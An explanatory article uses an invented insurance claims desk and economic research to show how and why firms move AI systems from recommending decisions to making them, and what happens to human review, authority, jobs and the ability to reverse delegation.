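# Why firms remove humans from decisions, and how fast they do it

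## What does it mean to take a human out of a decision?

Firms have let software make decisions for decades, mostly by fixed rules, such as declining a card payment when the account is empty. Newer AI systems let them also hand over choices that used to need a person's judgment, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or whether a change to a program is safe to release. Economists study how this transfer affects costs and wages. Researchers in AI safety and governance study it because people who stop making a decision may also lose the ability to correct it. Firms rarely hand over a decision all at once, and much of the vocabulary describes the arrangements in between.

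### One claims desk, four arrangements

An invented insurer's claims desk receives 480 household claims a day. In one, a customer reports a wet kitchen ceiling. The policy covers a burst pipe but excludes slow seepage, and the photographs could show either, so someone has to decide which to accept as the cause. This is a judgment task because it mainly involves weighing options and choosing between them. Checking that the policy number matches the customer's name, by contrast, is a fixed procedure.

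At first, a clerk handles every step of a claim. She reads the file, judges what probably happened, weighs paying against refusing, approves an amount, sends the money, and reviews the claim if the customer complains. These steps from information to action (predict, weigh, approve, act, review) make up the decision loop. At twenty minutes a claim, a clerk handles 24 in an eight-hour day, so the desk needs twenty clerks to handle 480 claims a day.

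Then the insurer buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends a payment, which a clerk approves or changes. If each review takes two minutes, two clerks can run the desk. Some months later the insurer lets the system decide and pay by itself, except for 24 claims a day, one in twenty, which one clerk reviews for the old twenty minutes each before any money is paid. Finally the insurer drops the sample, and nobody looks at the system's payments until a customer complains or an auditor reads the quarter's totals.

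A person is in the loop when they approve each decision, on the loop when they watch and can step in, and out of the loop when no person acts before the result. The clerk who checks a sample of claims is on the loop. If the system gets 2% of claims wrong, it makes about ten errors a day, but she will see only one of them every two days or so.

*Principles into Practice*, a guide to AI and military ethics, warns that phrases like "in the loop" cause trouble when nobody defines the loop. A manager who approves a rule letting the system pay any claim under £2,000 is in the loop when the rule is set, but not when the system applies it to each claim. For measuring how fast firms remove humans from decisions, the useful loop is the decision on a single claim. The guide uses a separate label, "after-the-loop", for people who only review and give feedback once the operation is over. An auditor reading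 quarterly totals would fit that label.

Economists also distinguish automation, where AI does a task in a person's place, from augmentation, where AI helps a person do it. Which one applies depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. When the clerk approves the AI's recommendations, the insurer has automated the reading and most of the weighing, and augmented the approval.

Real insurers use several of these arrangements. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state regulators, surveyed car insurers for a report in December 2022. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey*, 96 companies used AI claims models to inform adjusters, the staff who assess claims. Fifty used them to set settlement amounts, nine to approve claims and none to deny them. Those counts are too old to describe the present, but they show that some car insurers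 let AI approve claims before any let it deny them. By contrast, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* overview lists both approvals and denials among life insurers' uses of AI.

The software doesn't have to improve at any point in the invented sequence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes this point about AI agents, systems that take actions with tools, often over many steps. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Designers can require a capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple job.

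Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide the decision process into initiation (making a proposal), ratification (deciding whether to approve it), implementation and monitoring. They argue that when decision makers do not bear most of the financial consequences, organisations survive by giving ratification and monitoring to different people from those who initiate and implement. Where the same few people do everything, those people usually own the firm and carry its losses. A claims system that proposes, approves and pays fits neither pattern, because it combines the steps and has no money at stake. The insurer's owners carry the losses, and their only remaining control is to monitor decisions after they are made.

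Moving a system from recommending payments to making them matters even when the recommendations stay the same, because permission to act directly removes a chance for someone to review the action first (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution for purposes of control.

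### Keeping the signature, losing the influence

The clerk who approves recommendations has the right to refuse any of them, but she may have little effect on what the insurer pays. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, she does best to accept his proposal, because choosing without information could turn out worse. So the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

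If the claims system takes the subordinate's place, it might reach a usable answer on 95% of claims. A clerk with twenty minutes per claim might work out the answer herself on 90% of them, which leaves the system with real authority over just under 10%. With two minutes, she might manage only 10%, and the system's share rises to about 86%. Her formal rights are the same in both cases. Rubber-stamping the system's answers need not be laziness, since it is the sensible response to knowing too little. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and two clerks facing 480 claims a day are both overloaded and short of time.

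The analogy is only partial. Their subordinate has career interests and works harder when he expects his proposals to stand, and neither is true of a claims model. In both cases, though, the proposal can differ from what is best for the firm. If a vendor tuned the system to close files quickly, it will recommend some payments that a well-informed clerk would refuse.

The system can also shape the decision before the clerk reaches the approval screen. Suppose it sorts her queue, chooses the photographs for the summary, and fills in "pay £1,840". She can accept with one button, but to refuse she must complete a page of reasons. In *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece that offers no measurements, company executive Tony Bader describes recruiters with AI shortlists and credit officers with risk scores who routinely defer because deadlines are close and a challenge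 takes extra work. The mechanism does not depend on AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same argument about research teams, where whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence the team considers can steer a decision without any right to approve it. By its standard, approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

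The order in which a clerk reads a claim and the machine's verdict also matters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) is about software security, but its arithmetic applies to any checker. Say the claims system errs on 4 claims in 100, and a clerk who forms her own view first misses a quarter of those errors. If her misses are independent of the machine's mistakes, 1 wrong claim in 100 gets through. Ghanem argues that a clerk who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. If she then misses three quarters of its errors, 3 wrong claims in 100 get through, even though the same clerk and system handle the claim and she still signs the file. Ghanem proposes measuring this effect by dividing the number of errors that get through by the number expected if the checks were independent. In this example, the ratio is three.

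### Jobs, decisions and the way back

Job losses, the delegation of decisions and the loss of power to reverse that delegation can happen separately, though they are easy to confuse. At the invented claims desk, eighteen of the twenty jobs were cut when the system began to recommend decisions, before it had formal authority over any claim. Letting it pay claims by itself, with one in twenty sampled for review, delegated 456 decisions a day and cut one more job.

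Published reports on insurers that use AI describe different changes in staffing and workload. *AI is already penetrating the insurance industry* (Schlenker, 2026) lists State Farm among the insurers already using AI across their businesses. State Farm also plans to add about 3,000 people, or 10%, to its claims workforce during 2027, according to *State Farm to Increase Claims Workforce by 3,000* (Insurance Journal, 2026). *How Farmers used AI to free up 16.4 million agent hours* (Davis, 2026) reports that the servicing workload of Farmers agents fell 35% without cuts to roles. The home insurer Hippo designed its AI claims workflow to handle 30–35% more claims with its current staff, which means less human time per claim but no job losses, according to *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (Beinsure, 2026).

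Lemonade, an insurer that markets itself on AI, says that the amount of risk it insures grew roughly 65% while its headcount fell. In the same comparison, GEICO's headcount fell about 26% as its business shrank, so jobs can disappear for reasons unrelated to who makes decisions. These figures don't show how many claims a person still judges. Similarly, *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models when AI replaces human work but leaves open whether a manager retains final responsibility.

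Reversal can mean undoing a single action, such as a mistaken insurance payment, or taking the whole task back from the machine. An insurer may be able to do the first but not the second. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, discussed both in a talk to US regulators, recorded in the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). For single actions, Imsirovic wanted logs, a way to roll the process back to a safe state, and a person with the authority to override. For the whole task, Imsirovic asked how hard a tool is to replace or unwind once an important workflow depends on it. Imsirovic said firms drift into this dependence when a pilot works, more people use the tool, and its uses spread, and the company notices only later that the process around it never caught up.

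Reversing the delegation depends on staff as much as software. To go back to the old way after dropping the sample, the invented insurer would have to find twenty people who can tell seepage from a burst pipe. Bader asks where such people will come from if juniors no longer do the work that teaches judgment. The insurer keeps its formal right to reverse the delegation, but it becomes less able to do so in practice as clerks leave and it doesn't hire trainees.

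### Measuring the pace

No single statistic tracks all this. Researchers and firms use several, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions without review | Claims the system pays before any person looks, out of all claims | Whether the remaining reviews have any effect; how much money the unreviewed claims involve |
| Override rate | Recommendations that a person rejects or changes, out of those they see | Whether a low rate reflects a good machine or an inattentive clerk |
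| Time per review | Minutes a person spends before approving | Whether they looked at the right thing; better displays also shorten careful reviews |
| Length of unattended work | How long, or for how many steps, an agent runs before a person steps in | The stakes: an hour of drafting letters may matter less than one second of paying |
| Share of firms adopting | Firms that use AI at all | Depth: a website chatbot and automatic claim payment count the same |
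| Labour share | The fraction of income or output value that goes to workers | Who decides; it also moves with prices, profits and the mix of industries |

The override rate is the easiest measure to misread. A 2% rate could mean that the system errs on 2% of claims and the clerk catches every error, or that the system errs on 10% and the clerk catches a fifth of the errors. To tell which, someone has to know the right answers independently of the system and the clerk.

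Firms' own descriptions are of limited help in judging whether a human has been taken out of a decision. Imsirovic told the regulators that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. Imsirovic had heard this mostly in conversation and had seen little of it in writing. As more concrete evidence, Imsirovic suggested a case in which a person challenged the result, changed it or stopped the process. Even such a case would not show whether reviewers generally have the information, time and authority to intervene, which people who design for meaningful oversight try to give them.

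The six measures also don't capture whether a firm can return decisions to people. An insurer could test this by switching its automated system off for a day and counting how many claims its remaining staff can settle.

### The puzzle

In the countries with data, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier, according to OECD figures that Bader cites. The productivity gains that economists can measure are still small, and many firms are keeping their approval steps until the case for dropping them gets stronger. Imsirovic described agentic AI at insurers as mostly in early pilots, partly because companies are wary of the operational and regulatory risks.

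In some places, though, firms are removing the approval step. According to Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary*, more than half of the company's claims are automated and paid instantly. That figure comes from Lemonade's own pitch to investors and doesn't show what checks follow. Imsirovic also cited work by the UK's AI Security Institute with the Bank of England on more than 177,000 tools built for AI agents. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers through which an agent can make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These counts cover what agents can do, and a person may still approve each payment.

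At the invented desk, nearly all of the labour saving came from the recommendations. Ending approval of every claim saved one clerk's wage and ending the sample checks saved another, but about ten wrong decisions a day now go out unchecked. An insurer that accepts this must either value something besides the two wages, perhaps faster payment or room to grow, or be deciding on more than measured efficiency. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* points to research on institutions that allows for the second explanation, in which regulation, professional standards and the wish to look legitimate also govern whether an organisation adopts, delays or rejects a technology.

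## When is a machine cheap enough to take over a task?

The invented insurer saved only two wages by ending its approvals and then its sample checks. Economists call the standard model of automation task-based because it treats output as the result of many tasks. In this model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less, so even a saving of two wages is reason enough to automate.

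### The adoption rule

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but need more capital, and found that firms adopt them only in countries with high productivity, because wages are higher there. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, consider a worker and a machine that each produce one unit of a task. The machine takes *k* units of capital, and each unit costs the firm *R* in interest and wear. The firm uses the machine only if *R* × *k* is no more than the wage, *w*. So a machine that costs £20,000 a year to own replaces a worker paid £30,000 but not one paid £15,000, even if the two workers do the same job equally well.

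When people and machines work at different speeds, the firm compares the cost per unit of output. If the claims clerk costs £30 an hour and settles three claims an hour, each claim costs £10, and the firm will switch to any system that settles claims for less. (Taxes on labour raise the clerk's side of the comparison, as does any worker rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere.)

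The machine's cost per claim also depends on the number of claims. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI has a fixed cost for each task, such as the cost of training or fine-tuning. Suppose a claims system has a fixed cost of £900,000 a year and costs another £1 per claim to run. The invented insurer handles 480 claims a day over 250 working days, or 120,000 a year, so the system costs £8.50 a claim and replaces the clerks. A rival with half as many claims would pay £16 a claim and keep its clerks, unless a vendor spread the fixed cost over many insurers.

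### What happens to the workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use a model to work out when automation hurts workers. They rank an industry's tasks from those best suited to machines to those best suited to people. Machines do the tasks up to *I*, and people do the rest, up to the newest task, *N*. In the simplest case, labour's share of the work is *N* − *I*.

Automation raises *I*. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. Production also gets cheaper, so output grows and firms need more labour for the tasks people still do, which is the productivity effect. Separately, firms may invent tasks in which people have the advantage, such as auditing a claims model. This raises *N* and produces the reinstatement effect, which has been large in the past. About half of employment growth between 1980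 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

A firm will switch to a machine that is even slightly cheaper than labour, so the number of tasks people lose need not be proportional to the gain in productivity. Suppose a firm pays 100 for labour each time it performs some task, a machine would do it for 97, and such tasks make up 5% of the firm's total costs. Switching saves 3% of that 5%, so productivity rises by about 0.15%, and people lose all of those tasks. If the machine cost 40, productivity would rise by about 3%, and people would lose the same tasks.

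The machine that costs 97 is an example of so-so automation, which displaces workers while barely lowering costs or raising output. If wages were 60% of the firm's costs before the switch and 55% after, output would have to grow by about 9% to restore the total wage bill, but the gain is only 0.15%. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about mediocre automation technologies than brilliant ones. Their standard example is the self-checkout kiosk. In Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, Acemoglu describes companies that spend $1 million on slightly productive technology when they would have paid workers the same amount.

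Real firms face switching costs, such as retraining and the risk of a failed launch, which could easily use up a saving of 3. A cautious firm might wait until the machine costs 90, which lowers the threshold without changing the rule. A firm can also automate only part of a task. Researchers featured by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy want managers to consider this option before choosing all or nothing.

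The theory also predicts a small gain at the moment of switching when machines improve gradually. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that a firm which switches as soon as the two costs are equal gains nothing at that instant. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. If the machine that costs 97 gets 3% cheaper every year while labour stays at 100, it will cost about 72 after ten years, and the firm's total saving will have grown from 0.15% to about 1.4%.

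### Adding up the savings

By a version of Hulten's theorem, multiplying the share of costs by the average saving also gives an estimate for a whole economy. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) applied this to AI and estimated that total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, would rise by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu thought even that might be too high. But the calculation used the estimates of AI's reach and usefulness available then, and both rise as AI improves, so the number is now mostly of historical interest.

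Acemoglu's estimate was sensitive to those inputs even in 2024. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. That comes to about 7% over the decade, ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Estimates for past automation differ even more. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, find that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by only 3% in total between 1980 and 2016. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in US private business up to 2023 would not have happened. Much of the gap is probably due to definitions, because Jones and Tonetti count the later improvement of the machines as well as the saving from the switch. Their figure is also rough, since they used ChatGPT's Deep Research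 to establish which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

In LaMontagne's *AI and Productivity*, Neil Thompson of MIT calls current estimates of how much more productive AI makes people "pretty small." He attributes this to overhead, citing research by the economist Anders Humlum in which roughly half of the time people spent using language models went to managing them, including checking quality and refining prompts.

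In the task model, the time a person spends checking a machine's work is part of the machine's cost. Suppose a system costs 70 to run and 35 to check, while a worker costs 100. With checking, the system costs 5 more than the worker. If the firm stops checking, the system costs 30 less, though it works no better. A firm comparing costs can therefore make a machine cheap enough to take over a task by removing the person who checks it.

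### One slow approval

Checking also takes time, and the delay can matter more than the wages. Suppose the claims system needs one minute to read a file, check the policy, propose an amount and send the money. The clerk's approval takes two minutes and costs £1, but each claim first waits three hours in her queue. The table compares some ways to speed this up, assuming a third clerk would shorten the wait to ten minutes.

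| Arrangement | Clerks' wages per claim | Time until payment |
|---|---|---|
| Two clerks approve every claim | £1.00 | 183 minutes |
| The same, with a system twice as fast | £1.00 | 182.5 minutes |
| Three clerks approve every claim | £1.50 | 13 minutes |
| No approval | £0 | 1 minute |

Buying a faster system achieves almost nothing, because the machine's steps don't hold up the payment. Removing the approval saves £1 and just over three hours. If customers or managers care about speed, the time saved may well be a stronger reason to remove it than the money.

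Still, most of the delay comes from the queue, not the clerk's two minutes of judgment. Two clerks with 480 reviews a day have no spare time, so they can't clear a backlog. A third clerk would remove over 90% of the delay for 50p a claim and keep human approval. But this gets more expensive as the machine allows the desk to handle more claims. With ten times as many claims, two-minute approvals would need twenty clerks, as many as the desk employed before it bought any AI.

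A firm may also give AI a step in the middle of a process just to save on wages, even if a person does that step better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result. If a person does a step in the middle, the AI's work before and after that step needs separate checks.

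A claim might have three steps: extracting the facts, deciding the cause, and drafting the payment letter. If the clerk needs four minutes to check any piece of AI work and three to decide the cause herself, that step, taken alone, should stay with her. When the AI does only the other two steps, she spends eleven minutes on the claim: four checking the facts, three deciding the cause, and four checking the letter. If the AI does all three steps and gets the whole chain right 80% of the time, it needs 1.25 attempts on average. She spends four minutes checking each attempt, so the average claim takes her five minutes. Handing over all three steps is therefore faster, even though she can decide the cause in less time than she needs to check the AI's decision.

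In this example the AI takes over once it gets the whole chain right more than about 36% of the time. Improving from 10% to 35% therefore has no effect, but a further rise to 40% leads the firm to reorganise the desk. Demirer and colleagues expect such jumps in general, so better AI may have little effect for a while and then change many jobs at once. Until then, the links between steps can protect jobs for a long time. Automatic telephone switchboards existed in the 1880s, but the number of human operators peaked only in the 1930s, at about 180,000, according to AEI's *To understand AI adoption focus on the interdependencies*.

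Usage data fit the chain model. Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of occupational tasks with records of how people use Anthropic's models. They found that AI tends to perform adjacent steps, and that it is more likely to perform a given kind of step in occupations where it also performs the neighbouring ones. One weakness is that the order of the steps came from a GPT model rather than from observing workplaces. The arithmetic also holds only if the clerk catches every failure with a single check at the end, and a wrong cause may be hard to spot in a well-written letter.

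### When the remaining human work gains value

Workers can also benefit from being at a bottleneck. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which each task affects the value of the others and a worker divides limited time among them. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

In a simple example, an assessor has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it, and the value of the work is the two qualities multiplied together. Splitting the day evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now a machine takes over the first task and does it at a quality of 0.4, below the assessor's 0.5. The assessor spends the whole day on the second task, so the work is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is 60% more than before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that forecasts which add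 up the tasks AI could do will overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

This works only if the employer lets the worker keep the freed time. The invented insurer cut eighteen clerks and gave the remaining two a tenth of the previous time for each claim. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that pay also becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible prospect, because the worker contributes more but the firm has a better alternative to employing them.

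Which tasks the machine takes also matters. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that removing an occupation's simpler tasks raises the value of the remaining expertise, whereas removing its most complex tasks means the remaining work requires less expertise. A firm that gives a machine a judgment task and keeps a person to approve the results often removes the complex part of the job. Demirer and colleagues describe a firm that replaces several skilled workers with one person, possibly less skilled, who oversees the AI. That person is cheaper, but may also be less able to recognise a wrong decision.

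Jones and Tonetti apply the bottleneck idea to the whole economy. They call the tasks that limit output weak links, and assume that more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.3). If there were ten equally important tasks, and output of nine became unlimited while output of the tenth stayed the same, total output would rise to only about 2.7 times its starting level. Computers became vastly more powerful, yet their share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, which is some evidence that other tasks had become the constraint.

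Forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend heavily on the assumed pace of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that the fast scenario's 13% growth by 2040 is too low, and expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Past data can't settle the disagreement because people were still doing many of the essential tasks throughout the period covered.

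The last human step in a firm's process is a bottleneck, so it is valuable, and the firm gains a great deal by automating it, because everything else waits for it. Whether the person keeps the step depends on whether a machine can do it acceptably, and on who judges what is acceptable.

### Late errors and missing authority

The simple cost comparison counts every finished task equally, even a wrongly refused claim. Suppose a claim costs 100 for the clerk to process and 97 for the machine, and each error eventually costs 200. The machine's advantage disappears if its error rate is just 1.5 percentage points higher than the clerk's. A manager sees the saving this quarter, but the errors may lead to complaints and lawsuits a year later, perhaps charged to another department's budget. Ignoring the cost of errors is especially risky with so-so automation because it saves so little.

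The model also leaves out authority. It counts the clerk's approval as two minutes of labour, worth £1, although that approval is also the insurer's last chance to stop a payment. Nor does the model assign any value to being able to reverse the automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that a task never returns to people once machines have taken it over. That is a reasonable simplification for decades of industry data, but it excludes the insurer's choice of whether to bring clerks back if its automatic payments went wrong after they had left.

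## Why do firms automate when the productivity gain is small?

A firm compares a machine's cost with what it pays its workers, which can be more than their time is worth to the rest of the economy, because part of the wage may be a rent and part goes to taxes. Automating may also spare the firm disputes with staff. So a firm can save money by automating even when total output barely rises or even falls. Managers may also consider how investors will react or what the machine will cost next year.

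### Pay above the going rate

Suppose an insurer pays an assessor 100, and the assessor's best alternative is a job that pays 80. A machine that does the same work costs 90. The insurer switches and gains 10, while the assessor moves to the other job and loses 20. Society is 10 worse off, because it has spent 90 on a machine to free a worker whose time is worth only 80 elsewhere. In the table, only the machine's cost changes.

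| Machine's cost | Firm's gain | Worker's loss | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 30 | 20 | +10 |

The 20 that the worker loses is the worker rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo trace such rents to bargaining, licensing rules, social norms and "efficiency wages", which are extra pay that firms offer to keep people working hard. They don't count pay for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions as rent. If a mine pays 100 because nobody would go underground for less, a machine that costs 90 is a real gain.

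In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, each task pays a base wage multiplied by a markup, which is 1 when workers earn no rent and higher when they do. The firm compares the machine's cost with the marked-up wage, so if machines are equally good at several tasks, it gains most by automating the ones with the highest markups. A planner who cared about total output would want more people in those jobs, because the high wage had already led firms to hire too few. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of these jobs rent dissipation.

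The insurer and the assessor could avoid the waste by agreeing on a wage of 85, which is more than the assessor would earn in the other job and less than the insurer would pay for the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that their result fails if firms and workers bargain this efficiently. It holds only if wages can't fall far enough, perhaps because a national union contract fixes them or because the firm relies on high pay to motivate people it can't easily monitor.

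To look for rent dissipation in US data from 1980 to 2016, they divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and whether people were born in the US. They estimated what share of its tasks each group had lost to automation, based on the fall in labour's share of income in industries that adopted robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, and on how much routine work the group did in those industries. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution had lost 15–20% of their tasks.

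No dataset records rents directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them in two ways. The first compares people within a group. The lowest-paid members presumably earned no rents, so their losses measure the fall in the base wage. For every 10 percentage points of tasks a group lost, wages near the bottom fell by about 16%, while wages between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25–30%. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the extra fall to lost rents.

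Their other method uses signs that a job pays a rent, meaning more than the worker could earn elsewhere. One sign is that people rarely quit, since they have no special reason to keep a job whose high pay only makes up for bad conditions. Groups that lost more tasks to automation moved towards jobs that people quit more often, which suggests that the lost jobs had paid rents. Estimates from these signs put pay in the automated jobs 19% to 44.5% above what the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central figure of about 35%.

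Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the loss of rents, or pay above the ordinary wage, cancelled 90% of the productivity gain from automation's cost savings. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If the ordinary wage is 100, the automated job paid 135. They assume that automation saves 30% of that cost, or 40.5. The displaced worker loses 35, which cancels about 86% of the saving. The 90% figure comes from their full model, which also follows displaced workers as they compete for other jobs. If rents were 20%, the model gives 60%, and if they were 50%, automation made the US less productive. Losses of 60% to 90% reduce the productivity gain over the whole period from 3% to between 0.3% and 1.3%. In the central case, automation raised the average real wage by 0.5%, instead of the 4.5% it would have added without the loss of rents.

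The assumed saving of 30% is the weak point, because it comes from industrial robots in manufacturing and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to every industry for lack of better data. In the short calculation, lost rents would cancel only about half of a 50% saving, but more than all of a 20% saving. The evidence that automation took better-paid jobs is stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

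It is also unclear how far the result applies to professional judgment. Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar rates of rent loss among workers with and without college degrees, and licences, which they count as a source of rents, are common in medicine and law. But their method assumes that firms automated only routine tasks, and people with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks in those years. An actuary's high salary may also reflect scarce skill, in which case using a cheaper machine benefits society as well as the firm. A licence that raises pay can also protect the job if the law requires a licensed person to approve the machine's output.

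The order in which firms automate does carry over to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo report what they call suggestive evidence that rent dissipation weakened over time, as it should if firms start with the tasks that pay the highest rents. AI that can handle judgment tasks gives firms a new set of jobs to automate, and they have the most to gain by starting with the overpaid ones.

### Taxes on workers and on machines

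Taxes can similarly make a firm's saving larger than society's when displaced people end up working less. Suppose an employer spends 100 on a worker, of which 30 goes to taxes and 70 to the worker, who would not do the job for less. A machine costs 90 and bears almost no tax. If the firm switches and the worker stops working, the firm gains 10 and the government loses 30 in revenue. The worker is about as well off as before, so society loses 20. If the worker instead finds another job with the same pay and tax, the government loses nothing and society gains the firm's 10.

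Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that US taxes take 25.5–33.5% of labour income. They estimate that taxes took about 20% of the return on software and equipment in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. In their model, the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to those rates would cut the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4%, but the benefit to households would be worth only 0.38% of their consumption.

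If lawmakers can't change those taxes, Acemoglu and colleagues propose an extra tax of about 10% on automation. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10%. The tax would discourage so-so automation, which society loses little by giving up, and have little effect on the more useful kind.

The 2025 tax law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, reduced taxes on machines again by permanently letting firms deduct the full cost of equipment and software in the year they buy them. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the corporate tax rate on the return from new equipment fell from 10.8% to 3.3%, and that the rate for prepackaged software fell from 20.2% to 1.8%. These estimates come from a different model than the earlier rates, so they don't continue the same series.

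The cost of a machine falls much less than the tax rate does, because the tax applies only to the return on the investment. Suppose investors need a 6% return after tax and software loses a third of its value every year. Cutting the tax rate from 20.2% to 1.8% then lowers the annual cost of owning $100 of software from about $40.90 to $39.40, a saving of less than 4%. For business assets as a whole, the Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 tax changes cut the cost of using capital by 2.3% and would raise investment by about 1.4%. Savings this small could change a firm's decision in the minority of cases where it is close.

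Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the free-market Cato Institute, argues that the tax bias toward automation hardly exists. Firms already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct machines the same way treats the two equally rather than subsidizing machines. The main remaining difference for the firm's choice is the employer's payroll tax, and economists generally think workers bear most of it through lower pay. The Congressional Research Service's figures partly support this view, since software is now taxed at the same 1.8% rate as a firm's investment in its employees' skills.

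But Michel's argument is about whether the tax system gives the firm an incentive to automate. Even if workers bear the whole tax, the firm can save more by automating than society does. The firm pays 100 for someone who receives 70, and if that person stops working, the government loses the 30 in tax.

Tax breaks for capital matter even less when a firm buys AI as a service. The firm pays the vendor a subscription or a fee for each use, and can generally deduct it as an ordinary expense in the same year, as it would a wage. The remaining difference is that the firm owes payroll tax on the clerk's wage but not on the vendor's fee. The vendor does own capital, and it benefits from the 2025 law on both its servers and its research. How much of that benefit reaches customers depends on how hard vendors compete on price.

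When the invented insurer stopped having a clerk approve claims, it already had the system, so it didn't need to buy anything. In the US it would have saved the clerk's wage and the payroll tax, and a tax deduction for software wouldn't have affected the decision. Tax breaks on capital may help explain why firms acquire AI, but not why they later remove the person who checks it.

### Scrutiny and control

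Employees can go on strike, talk to journalists or sue their employer. Automating to avoid these problems benefits a firm in ways that productivity figures largely leave out. Part of the benefit is a real saving, because disputes take time and money. The rest is a transfer from workers, such as when the firm avoids paying for safer conditions it would otherwise have had to provide.

In *Forced to Change?*, Li, Huang and Shi (2025) looked for this motive among US public companies between 2010 and 2018. They compared firms' AI investment, measured mainly by the number of AI-related job adverts, before and after the media exposed labour problems at the firm. According to the paper's supplementary online appendices, AI investment did not change in the year of the exposure but was 15.3% higher a year later and 17.6% after two years. The firms did not increase their spending on other information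 technology in response.

Li, Huang and Shi found that higher AI investment led to less use of labour, and they conclude from this that the firms wanted to automate, particularly the work of highly skilled employees. Shi says in the University of Miami's *Labor feeling the squeeze from AI's advance* (2025) that a firm may fix a problem at first, but later looks for ways to replace the workers because the fix is costly. Huang's example is Uber, which put more money into self-driving technology as it fought in court over the status of its drivers. That fits the theory, but a taxi company has an obvious reason to want driverless cars even without a dispute with its drivers.

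The statistical evidence is only suggestive. Exposed firms were about twenty times as large as the others on the study's logarithmic measure, and large firms differ from small ones in many ways that affect AI investment. When Li, Huang and Shi reweighted the sample to make the two groups comparable, the effect was significant only at the 10% level, and two other checks gave equally weak results. A comparison over time is more persuasive, because exposed and unexposed firms followed similar paths for three years before the exposure and then moved steadily apart.

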